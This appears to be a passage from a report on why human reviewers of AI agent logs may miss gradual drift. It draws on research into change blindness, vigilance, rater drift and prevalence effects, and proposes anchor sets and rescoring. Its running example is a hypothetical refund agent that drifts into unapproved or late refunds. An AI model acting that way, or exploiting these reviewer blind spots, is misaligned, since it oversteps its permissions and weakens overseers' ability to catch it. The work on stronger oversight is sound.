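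Suppose the furniture shop's refund agent becomes more lenient over a year and an engineer then restores the version from the first March. With implicit updating, a reviewer who noticed nothing in those 12 months might see an abrupt change in the week of the restoration, and might even report the correct behaviour as the fault. These experiments have not shown that memory for logs works this way. If it does, a few old logs placed among the current ones might stand out, as the starting view did for Hollingworth and Henderson's viewers.

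### Would it help to have the old log?

Unlike the people who watched these videos, a log reviewer can reopen the earlier state. How much this helps depends on why people miss slow changes.

One explanation is that the new image overwrites the memory of the old one. Another, which Frey and colleagues favour for their own results, is that the memory survives but is too poor to be useful. If reviewers miss drift for either reason, a stored log solves the problem because its text does not change, but the reviewer has to reread the old log instead of relying on memory.

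The remaining explanation is that people don't compare the old state with the new one. Some studies of classic change blindness found that people could retain information about both states and still miss the difference, apparently for this reason. If that is the reason, an archive of old logs would help little by itself. The shop would have to make comparison part of the reviewer's task, for example by asking for each log whether the agent would have done the same in March.

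Frey and colleagues propose a way to test whether people miss gradual change because their memory is poor or because they fail to compare. People's stable memory was good enough to reject a very different colour, so if poor memory is the cause, they should notice a slow change between two colours that far apart. If they still miss it, a failure to compare is the more likely cause.

In the study that introduced the videos, about three-quarters of viewers missed the slow fade from blue to yellow. The later experiments suggest that people can tell such distant colours apart even after the cartoon cover, so at least some of those viewers probably failed to compare the colours. This evidence is inconclusive because different people took part in the two studies and nobody checked what the viewers of the blue-to-yellow videos remembered.

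People can miss a difference even with both versions in view. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, compares change blindness to the puzzle of finding differences between two pictures printed side by side. Players of that puzzle aren't limited by memory or by how long the pictures are visible. She argues that much of the difficulty comes from peripheral vision, which loses detail in cluttered scenes.

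Her group sorted changes into easy, medium and hard by how long people took to find them in a flickering picture. They then told observers what each change was and tested how far away from it the observers could look and still see it. Observers had to look much nearer to the hard changes. Knowing what the change was did not remove the difficulty, and someone who didn't know would have to keep moving their eyes until they looked near it.

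The search problem is similar for logs, although the limits of peripheral vision explain little about how people understand sentences. Two 200-step logs may differ only in that the agent no longer asks why the customer wants a refund. A reviewer with both logs open (a setup discussed in the later section on review designs) still has to find where the question is missing. This would be much easier if the reviewer were told to look for something specific rather than to find whatever has changed.

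### The coin-jar experiments

Gradual change might also affect how reviewers judge behaviour they do see. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported that people approve of others' dishonesty more readily when it grows in small steps. A later replication attempt failed, and Bazerman no longer stands by the claim. The design is still relevant because the participants' job was close to a log reviewer's.

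Participants looked at photographs of a jar that always contained about $10 in pennies. Each photograph had an estimate of the amount under it, which might have come from another participant with a financial reason to exaggerate. To approve the estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. For one group, the estimate rose by about 40 cents a round, from $10 in round 1 to $14 in round 11. For the other, it stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. From round 11 onwards, both groups judged the same estimates, which were about 40% too high.

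The table gives the share of these inflated estimates that each group approved. It covers rounds 11 to 16, except for the second study, in which approvals ended after round 12.

| Study | Participants | What approvers earned | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of each approved estimate, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in study 1 | 43% | 12% |
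| 3, with incentive | 73 | As in study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentive | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

In the first study, people earned 56 cents for approving a $14 estimate. The computer checked about one approval in ten, and the approver lost $5 if the estimate was outside the 10% limit, so approving a false estimate lost 50 cents on average. People could therefore knowingly approve a false estimate without expecting to lose money, which made approval a poor measure of whether they had noticed. To address this, Gino and Bazerman removed the incentive in part of the third study and paid for accuracy in the fourth. They reported that the gap between gradual and abrupt change remained, although people approved far fewer false estimates when they earned money for detecting them.

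They attributed the gap partly to people using past behaviour as the benchmark for new behaviour, and partly to a failure to notice. In the second study, participants' own estimates in the last four rounds averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. This suggests that the slow rise had shifted people's sense of what the jar held, but not by enough to explain the approvals, because $14 is still 26% more than $11.14. In the third study, people in the gradual condition decided faster, in 5.6 seconds on average against 7.4. When asked to complete word fragments, they produced fewer words such as "fraud" and "cheat".

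Even if the results were reliable, the design would have a weakness. By round 11, the gradual group had judged seven estimates outside the 10% limit and the other group had judged none, so the groups differed in how much exaggeration they had seen as well as in how fast it grew. Repetition by itself also seemed to raise approval. In the first study, the group that saw the jump approved the first $14 estimate 3% of the time and the sixth 37% of the time.

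### The failed replication

On 25 February 2025, Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected and held the data for their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper, that it had not confirmed the results, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. In the statement, he didn't say which study the team repeated or give the size of any effect. According to his answers on the same page, Gino took part in collecting the data for all four studies, he never had access to the raw data, and he does not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

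FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page, part of a public atlas of replication attempts, lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful one. Neither website mentions a retraction. Because of the failed replication, the percentages in the table should not count as evidence that reviewers excuse gradual misconduct, but the failure doesn't show the opposite either. Without this paper, it is an open question whether small steps make reviewers more lenient.

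The outcome is also a reason for caution in generalising from the picture experiments. Gino and Bazerman based their prediction partly on research into visual change blindness and suggested that a similar mechanism would operate when people judge conduct. This seemed reasonable in 2009, but a direct test did not support it. An operator makes the same inference when it assumes that log reviewers will miss drift because viewers miss a car changing colour.

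*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four studies in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had already engaged in minor forms, even though the payoffs were the same. This casts doubt on the slippery slope, since small steps don't always lead people further than a sudden one. The participants were deciding what to do themselves, so the studies didn't directly test whether people notice a change in somebody else.

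### From pictures and jars to written logs

None of these experiments tested reading. The colour videos lasted 20 seconds, and viewers answered moments after each video ended. A reviewer compares logs read weeks or months apart. By then, the precise, short-lived memory that Frey and colleagues found would be gone. Only the coarse memory could help, and it would probably be even coarser after a month of reading other logs.

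The rest of the picture also stayed almost the same while the colour changed. In the shop's logs, the customer, the product and the complaint are different every time, which should make a slow change in the agent harder to notice than the colour change.

Viewers detected the fade from purple to orange more often than the fade from blue to purple. Frey and colleagues observed that the first fade passed through a distinctly pink shade, which people who reported the change often mentioned. They suggest that a change may be easier to notice when it passes through a colour with its own name, though purple and orange are also further apart, so that fade changed colour faster. Many changes in an agent's behaviour have names too. A reviewer can recognise a category such as "paid without approval" in a single log and remember it for months. A slightly warmer tone or a slightly longer apology has no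 such label, and the colour results seem more relevant to changes of that kind.

The jar approvers had a written rule, the 10% limit, but they could only guess how much money was in the jar. A reviewer of the lamp refund has both the delivery date and the policy's limit in writing, so small steps are less likely to mislead the reviewer.

The largest gap is that these experiments tested a different kind of gradual change. In the videos and the jar task, the thing itself changed a little at each step, whereas the shop's late refunds only become more common. To notice that, a reviewer has to remember how often late refunds happened, and none of these experiments tested memory for frequency. A reviewer who records each breach and enters it in a CUSUM doesn't have to rely on memory to notice such a change, as long as they keep recognising the breaches.

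## Fatigue and lapses of attention in laboratories and in screening work

A running total of breaches is useful only if reviewers recognise the breaches. Someone who reads dozens of logs in a sitting, nearly all of them without a breach, may miss more towards the end. Psychologists have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the 1940s. Most of their evidence comes from people watching a display for a rare signal, which is a simpler task than reading logs.

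### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why radar operators in British military aircraft missed German submarines. He wanted to find the best length for a shift, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. In his Clock Test, observers spent two hours watching a six-inch pointer move in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report its occasional double steps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detections fell steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

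Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). A telephone call gives little rest, so exhaustion alone can't easily explain these results. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

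The steep early drop is a group average. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individual records rarely follow the same curve, so Mackworth's half-hour doesn't predict when a particular person will start to miss things.

### What declines during a watch

Mackworth mainly measured the share of signals that observers detected. That share can fall because observers become less sensitive, because they want more evidence before they respond, or because they stop attending to the display for a while.

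Two papers from 1963 gave conflicting evidence on whether observers lose sensitivity (d′) over time or adopt a stricter criterion. Broadbent and Gregory, who used both lights and sounds, found that the criterion became stricter while d′ held steady. Oddly, detections did not fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to spot a brief pause in a moving clock hand, and found that d′ declined. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory used a flash every 3.5 seconds, with a slightly brighter flash as the target, and again found no loss of sensitivity.

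Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed observers a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the others. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained such a target, depending on the group. Hit and false-alarm rates were both higher when targets were common, and both tended to fall during the session. Averaged over all the target rates, sensitivity (d′) did not change with time. The criterion for reporting a target became a little stricter, more so when targets were rare, and the rare-target condition is the closest to log review.

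Parasuraman (1979) tried to reconcile the conflicting results by distinguishing simultaneous tasks, in which each item contains everything the observer needs for the decision, from successive tasks, in which the observer has to compare each item with a standard held in memory. Among the studies he collected, sensitivity (d′) fell only in successive tasks with a fast stream of items, roughly one every 2.5 seconds or faster. In his own experiment, people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise (simultaneous) or for a tone slightly louder than usual (successive), at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations over 45 minutes, but d′ fell only in the fast, successive one.

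A later meta-analysis weakened that division. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of conditions, including many simultaneous tasks. They concluded that, in a wide range of tasks, observers do become worse at telling signals from other items.

The idea that people stop attending also dates from 1963, when Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers keep deciding whether to look at the display. Someone who is daydreaming produces neither hits nor false alarms. Suppose a log reviewer with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate skims a quarter of the logs without taking them in, and flags none of those. The hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 7.5%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.7 instead of 2.1, and a criterion of 0.59 instead of 0.22. The reviewer appears to have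 become both less sensitive and stricter, although they judge the logs they actually read as well as before.

Researchers can distinguish lapses from a loss of sensitivity by varying the strength of the signal. An observer with reduced sensitivity misses mainly faint signals, while one whose attention has lapsed also misses obvious ones. Klein and Feltmate describe a study that used this method and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Other researchers applied the method to a large dataset that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, and found evidence of lapses instead.

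### Why rare false alarms hide the cause

In log review, false alarms can easily be too rare to show that a reviewer has adopted a stricter criterion, a problem that Skinner and Giesbrecht warn about. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3 and catches 80% of problem logs, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. If a stricter criterion cuts the hit rate to 60%, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.3%. With 50 sound logs in each batch, the expected number of false alarms falls from 0.8 to 0.15, so there may well be none in either batch. Any calculation then has to use the same false-alarm rate for both batches, and it attributes the entire loss of hits to lower sensitivity.

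Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that this artefact could explain much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments, which are often short and easy. They asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. One group saw only ordinary objects among the other words, while another also saw creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When the researchers pooled all responses, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they analysed only the responses to words for creatures, sensitivity held steady, although the criterion still became stricter.

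Fraulini and colleagues criticised the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses, or false alarms near zero, can produce an artificial drop in sensitivity, but they think it unwarranted to conclude that no task produces a real one. They want researchers to repeat the earlier sorting of tasks with methods that avoid the artefact. Hemmerich and colleagues note that in later studies using varied signal strengths, only the criterion and lapses robustly predicted the decline. The evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion is therefore stronger than the evidence that their sensitivity falls, which still depends on the task and on how researchers measure sensitivity.

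Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a better test, in which observers watch a stream of images and respond to the few that stay on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. They start to miss more of these within three minutes, so researchers can measure the decline several times in one session. People also make few false alarms in this task, so the proposal depends on changing the instructions, rewards or target rate to make them respond more readily. Nobody had yet reported doing this with the task.

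### Overload, boredom and expectation

Psychologists also disagree about why performance declines. According to overload theories, constant monitoring uses up a limited mental resource, a view supported by steeper declines in harder tasks. According to underload theories, monotony lets the mind wander, and people do perform better when a task is more varied or engaging. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though this result has not always replicated.

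Some of the change may be a reasonable adjustment. People often overestimate the number of targets at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, supports this as a major reason for the stricter criterion. Those observers may not have been tired, and a break might not help them.

Hancock goes further and argues that the vigilance decrement is mostly a product of laboratories, where an experimenter imposes a long, pointless watch on someone with no stake in the result. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, because drivers of automated cars also detect fewer critical events as time passes. Still, Hancock's criticism is a good reason to look at people whose job is to search for rare targets.

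### The reading-order trial in English breast screening

In the English breast screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms. They work through batches of about 40 women, normally in the same order, so if both become less alert towards the end, they may miss the same cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having one specialist read the batch in reverse order would help. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial lasted a year at nearly all of the 46 centres and included 360 specialists and 1,194,147 women.

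| Outcome | Same order | Opposite order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The reversed order made no detectable difference. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), and the interval in the first row excludes an effect of that size. In 30 of the centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have masked an effect, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

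The team also looked at the first reader alone, because a null result for pairs of readers doesn't prove that each reader stayed equally alert. The odds of detecting a cancer were nearly identical at the first case and the 40th, but the share of women whom the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Adjusting for age and previous screening reduced the drop in the odds of recall from 17% to 11%, so part of the fall reflected which women came first. These analyses are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the team chose them after the trial and how long a reader had been working was not randomised.

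A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but readers often go through several without stopping. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) therefore used the trial's records to follow readers through up to 200 cases since their last break of at least 20 minutes. It also added 2,046 cancers that came to light within three years of screening, to estimate what readers had missed.

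Again, neither the cancer detection rate nor the share of cancers caught changed significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per case at the start to 55 at the 200th. These results fit a stricter criterion with a steady d′. Recalls also declined among readers who took the same batches in reverse order, so differences between the women can't explain the decline.

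"No significant change" does not rule out some decline. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, the interval runs from a fall of about a fifth in the odds to a rise of 3%. Over the first 50 cases, which take between half an hour and an hour, the largest fall within the interval is about 6%, so there was no steep early drop like the one in Mackworth's clock test. Readers also chose when to stop, so the longest sessions may come from days when they felt fresh.

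In a study of 610,104 women in the Norwegian programme, correct recalls fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases in a session. The English data can't exclude a 5% fall in correct recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that both groups of readers became stricter, but that the English readers started with such a low threshold that the women they stopped recalling showed only minimal signs. Norwegian readers, who also spent less time on each case, may have had less room to become stricter without missing cancers.

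### What a break changes

A break restored detection among Mackworth's observers, but in mammography its visible effect was on false alarms. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found higher recall rates in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten, using records from seven readers at one centre. The larger data set shows that the length of the break matters. Recall started at 5% in sessions that followed at least eight hours away from reading, and at 4.7% when sessions after shorter breaks, of 20 minutes or more, were also included.

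On this evidence, the English researchers recommend that screening programmes let experts read up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish. By contrast, the English cervical screening programme has required a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European aviation rules limit continuous viewing of baggage X-rays to about 20 minutes. A study at an international airport compared that 20-minute limit with sessions of up to an hour that screeners could end when they chose. The two groups detected the same share of simulated threats, and screeners reported more engagement when they controlled their own breaks. But the study had only 22 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and detection did start to decline with time when bags arrived quickly.

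Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are much more pessimistic about monitoring work in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*. They cite a scoping review in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Experience lessened the decline among lifeguards but did not remove it. They also say that time on task alone explained most of the variation in performance in many of these studies. This is an overstatement, because the statistic they quote, partial eta squared, leaves out variation due to other factors, such as stable differences between people.

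Their examples and the mammography results are compatible if the type of task matters. A lifeguard may have only a short time to spot a swimmer in trouble and can't extend it, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides.

### From watching a display to reading logs

A stored log also stays available, so its reviewers are less likely to suffer a decline like the one on Mackworth's clock. In a 1971 book, Broadbent reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that detections do not decline when the signal remains in view. Someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past as they happen is more like the radar operator.

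Log review is also much slower than these laboratory tasks. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each log sees 20 an hour, whereas Parasuraman's slower listeners heard 15 sounds a minute. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues provides little evidence about such slow work, because only four of its 138 conditions combined a slow rate with letters, numbers or other symbols. The average loss of sensitivity was zero in the single simultaneous condition and 0.78, slightly above the overall average, in the three successive ones. Four conditions are far too few to establish that this difference is real, but if it were, a reviewer with the refund policy open would have an advantage over one who compares each log with a remembered standard.

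Letting reviewers set their own pace has its own risk, because they can spend less time on each item. English mammography readers became about a quarter faster over 200 cases without a clear loss of detections. Experts can often tell at first glance whether an image contains something abnormal, so they may need only a short search afterwards. Reviewers can't judge a log this way. If the agent reads the delivery date at step 12 and pays at step 140, a reviewer who skims the middle may never connect the two. In the Norwegian study, faster reading accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in correct recalls, and the share could be larger for long texts.

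A single log can also be long enough to strain attention. Shalev gives the example of a spelling mistake, which is easier to find in one sentence than in a long text. Similarly, a reviewer's attention may lapse within an agent's log of hundreds of routine steps. The mammography studies can't show this because they measured change from one case to the next, and each case took about a minute.

People flag fewer items as a session goes on, and this is the finding most likely to apply to log review. It appeared in the laboratory and in both screening programmes, and it could easily mislead a team looking for gradual change. Suppose a reviewer at the furniture shop reads 40 logs from September in date order, and their flagging declines at the same rate as the English readers'. The flag rate would fall from 6.4% for the first days of the month to 4.6% for the last, and the refund agent would appear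 to be improving. Shuffling the logs would remove this false trend.

Session length matters for the same reason. If the decline is even, two sessions of 20 logs give an average flag rate of about 6.0%, while one session of 40 gives 5.5%. Moving from short sessions to long ones would therefore lower a team's flag rate by nearly half a percentage point, which is about the monthly rise in the agent's late refunds in the earlier example. The rate would stay lower in every later period, so it would no longer be comparable with a fixed baseline from the time of the short sessions.

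### Long shifts and dull work

Time on task is the time since the last break, which is different from tiredness built up over a day. The breast-screening trial gives some evidence about the effect of a day's reading. Readers detected cancer in 0.85% of women both when the batch was the first of the day for both readers and when both had already read at least one. However, readers typically examined only about two batches a day, so few of these were long days of reading.

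Radiологists' longer shifts have been associated with worse results. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours, which compared preliminary and final readings of 8,062 medical images. Major discrepancies, the kind that could affect a patient, occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours of a shift and 1% of earlier ones. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also found that major discrepancies were more common in longer shifts, later in a shift and under heavier workloads. Neither study assigned shifts at random, and urgent or difficult cases may be more common at some hours. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, since sleep loss also worsens the vigilance decrement in experiments.

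This seems relevant to log review because the radiologists, like log reviewers, were interpreting complicated material that stayed in view. It would apply most to someone who reads logs all day or after other demanding work. Short breaks every half-hour may do little for that kind of tiredness, and it would make more sense to limit total reading hours or schedule the hardest logs earlier.

Even a well-rested reviewer can get bored. In the shop's first March, 49 logs in 50 contain no late refund, and many look alike. Experiments suggest that more varied or engaging tasks help, while rewards improve performance only briefly. Mammography readers face even rarer targets, with cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, yet their performance showed no clear decline. But they are trained specialists who know that a miss could be fatal. They must read at least 5,000 cases a year, and every month their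 centres review cancers that appeared between screenings.

A log reviewer at the shop may have none of this and may never learn that they missed a late refund. The mammography results could therefore be too optimistic for reviewers with less training or less at stake. An operator that plants known problems to measure the hit rate could also tell reviewers which ones they missed, which is the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

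## How reviewers' own standards shift over weeks and months

Rater drift is a change in how the same reviewers apply the same rules. It lasts longer than tiredness, which a reviewer can recover from before the next session. By September, the furniture shop's reviewers might pass a goodwill gesture that they would have flagged in March, or two of them might have begun to read the policy differently from each other.

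### Observers who believed nobody was checking

Psychologists who study families often train observers to code what they see, then rely on those codes for months. In the 1960s and 1970s, many checked their observers' accuracy during training, but afterwards checked it only on announced days or not at all. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, tested whether observers are as accurate the rest of the time as they are when they know they are being checked.

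The researchers hired 18 students to code a film of three mothers and their children, using 19 categories for a person's behaviour and seven for other people's reactions. The students coded a new five-minute segment on each of 12 days. During training, which took the first four or five days, an experimenter scored their entries against a master coding. Training ended once a student had averaged at least 70% agreement on two consecutive days. The researchers then told the students that nobody else would code the remaining film. But a master coding existed for every segment, so the researchers could keep measuring accuracy in secret.

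Six students heard that nobody would check their work after training. Another six heard that the experimenter would later check about 20% of their sheets at random. The last six expected checks only in two announced sessions, the third and sixth after training.

Average agreement was 81% on the last day of training and 65% in the next session. It then stayed between 57% and 71%. All three groups showed the drop, and their overall averages did not differ significantly, so the prospect of a random check gave no clear benefit. The students who expected announced checks did significantly better on the two check days than on the days around them. Averaged over all 18 students, agreement was about 3.5 points higher on one check day and 6 points higher on the other than on neighbouring days. If only the six who expected a check improved, they gained roughly 10 and 18 points.

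With six students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from random checks. The drop after training also has several possible causes, because the students lost their daily scores and the open checks at the same time. Harder film may have contributed too, since everyone saw the segments in the same order and agreement was lower on segments with more varied behaviour (a correlation of −0.52). Inexperience is a less convincing explanation. In a 1971 study that Taplin and Reid cite, observers with at least three months of training and practice showed an even larger fall when secret checks replaced open ones.

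The students' accuracy fell abruptly rather than gradually, then levelled off, and the experiment took less than two weeks. The main lesson for log review is that a hit rate the shop measures in training or on an announced audit day will probably overstate the rate in an ordinary week. If the shop also takes its fixed baseline from that closely supervised period, a later fall in flags may come from the reviewers rather than the AI.

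### Scoring old work again

An agreement score doesn't show the direction of a change, because recording too much lowers the score as much as recording too little. Live ratings also don't show whether the raters or the people they rate have changed. *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2014) describes this problem in ratings of 458 middle-school teachers over two years, when both the teaching and the raters' behaviour could shift.

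Testing organisations use trend rescoring to check for rater drift. They ask current raters to rescore a selection of answers from an earlier exam. Because the answers haven't changed, a systematic difference between the old and new scores is an estimate of rater drift.

The shop could do this with its March logs. Let R(Sep, Mar) be the share of March logs that September's reviewers flag, and so on for the other combinations. Then

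R(Sep, Sep) − R(Mar, Mar) = [R(Sep, Sep) − R(Sep, Mar)] + [R(Sep, Mar) − R(Mar, Mar)]

The left side is the change shown on the shop's dashboard. The first bracket is the change in the logs, judged by September's standard, and the second is rater drift. Suppose reviewers flagged 10% of logs in both months, but flagged only 6% of a random sample of March logs when they reviewed it in September. The overall rate stayed at 10% because a 4-point drift towards leniency offset a 4-point rise in problems. That rise could still come from a change in the agent or in the mix of requests.

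A moderately large sample is enough to detect a big shift. The reviewer in the first section whose criterion became stricter went from 114 flags per 1,000 logs to 41. About 200 logs would give an 80% chance of detecting that change, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. A loss of sensitivity is harder to detect this way because it barely changes the number of flags.

A review team needs an anchor set of logs with agreed labels so that it can calculate reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate each time they review the set. The labels themselves depend on someone's judgement, so the team should set them once and record the reasons. Relabelling the set every year would let the standard move again. Old logs are of little use for measuring how reviewers handle tools or products introduced later. The team can add newer logs to cover these, but it should report results for the original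 set separately.

The announced check days in Taplin and Reid's experiment suggest that reviewers should not know which logs are anchors. The shop could mix them into the normal queue and shift all the dates in each log by the same amount, which hides the log's age without changing the interval between delivery and refund. Reviewers may also remember a log they have already judged, so it would be sensible to use a different part of the set each time.

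### Choosing which old logs to rescore

Testing organisations often select old answers to rescore by their original scores, for example an equal number with each score, so that rare scores are well represented. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, show that the obvious analysis of such a sample, a paired test of each answer's old score against its new one, can give badly wrong results.

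The furniture shop's figures illustrate why. When 2% of logs contain a problem, a reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 114 logs in 1,000, and 98 of those are false alarms. Suppose the shop picks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged logs from March, and an equally good reviewer reads them again. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the second one flags about 20 of the flagged logs and 10 of the unflagged ones. The number of flags falls from 100 to 30, so the second reviewer looks much more lenient even though both apply the same standard. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult logs, so the actual fall would be smaller.

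Donoghue and Sgammato instead compare new scores with what a second rater gave at the time. Among answers that first received score k, let x̄ₖ be the average score from a second rater on the original occasion and ȳₖ the average from current raters. The two averages come from separate samples of answers. With sₖ as the standard error of their difference and wₖ as the frequency of score k in the original scoring, their best-performing statistic is

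E = Σₖ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σₖ wₖ²sₖ²)

If nothing has changed, E roughly follows a standard normal distribution. In the shop's example, a second March reviewer would also have flagged about 20% of the logs that the first one flagged and 10% of the others. The September results would match these figures, and E would be close to zero.

They compared the methods on simulated scores, with 1,000 runs for each of 78,750 combinations of settings and between 50 and 1,000 rescored answers. The paired t-test raised far too many false alarms when the rescored sample contained equal numbers from each score category, but worked properly when the sample had the same proportions as the original scores. The statistic E gave a false alarm about 2% of the time under every sampling plan, below the intended 5%. It detected real changes in scoring 79% of the time, averaged over all the settings that included one.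 It almost always detected the largest shifts in strictness, which were one standard deviation of answer quality, and was least likely to detect a change when only 50 answers were rescored.

The shop shouldn't expect the same statistical power, because even the smaller simulated shift, half a standard deviation, is a large change in standards. The simulation settings also imply that when there were two possible scores, the rarer one made up nearly a fifth of the answers or more, whereas a careful reviewer may flag only 2% of logs.

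To use E in September, the shop must have arranged second readings in March. If it didn't, it can rescore a random sample of all its March logs and use the simpler paired test. A random sample of 200 would contain about 23 flagged logs, too few to show in detail which kinds of problem reviewers now treat differently.

### Rare problems and the reviewer's threshold

Standards can also shift in response to what reviewers see. People miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays. Misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people required stronger evidence before reporting one.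 Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, which would make them miss even obvious targets.

In other tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 21 students to judge whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 350th dots. By the end, this second group's category of blue had widened to include some dots they had earlier judged not blue. The first group's judgments did not change.

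The shift was hard to prevent. It persisted when students knew that blue dots would become rarer, and it was about as strong after a sudden drop as after a gradual one. In another experiment, with 91 students, some were told to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and others were also offered a chance at a $10 reward for consistency. The shift was smaller with the reward but, oddly, larger with the instruction alone.

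In the experiment closest to log review, participants played members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies, deciding whether to allow each one. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, after a fix removes most of the agent's late refunds, reviewers at the shop might start to flag slightly pushy wording that they used to accept, and the flag rate would understate the improvement.

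### When problems become more common

A team watching for worsening behaviour needs to know about the opposite case, in which problems become more common. Levari and colleagues tested this once, with 22 students and the coloured dots. In one group, the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, and students began to reject some dots that they had earlier accepted as blue. Log reviewers who reacted like this would become more lenient about borderline cases just as the agent got worse, which would hide part of the rise in problems, as the falling hit rate did in the earlier example.

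The evidence for this important case is thin. Levari and colleagues did not repeat the ethics experiment with unethical proposals becoming more common. The change in the dot experiment was also far larger than the shop's rise in late refunds from 2% to 8%.

How far reviewers' standards shift may depend heavily on how much the share of problem logs changes. According to range–frequency theory, which Levari has used to explain the effect, people judge an item partly by where it ranks among the items they have seen. When the share of blue dots falls from 50% to 6%, a dot from the middle of the colour range goes from being bluer than half of the others to being bluer than 94% of them. If problem logs rise from 2% to 8%, a borderline log only goes from being worse than 98% of the others to being worse than 92%. If this explanation is right, the standards of the shop's reviewers would barely shift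 until problems became much more common.

The effect also applies to judgements without a sharp boundary. Reviewers' standards can shift less on the 30-day limit than on whether an apology was excessive or an exception was reasonable.

### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, thought feedback might explain why rarity made people stricter in some experiments and looser in others. They gave online participants two rounds of the coloured-dot task, one with immediate feedback on whether each answer was correct and one without. In each round, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 of the 600 dots. The 51 people analysed became stricter with feedback and looser without it, while their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

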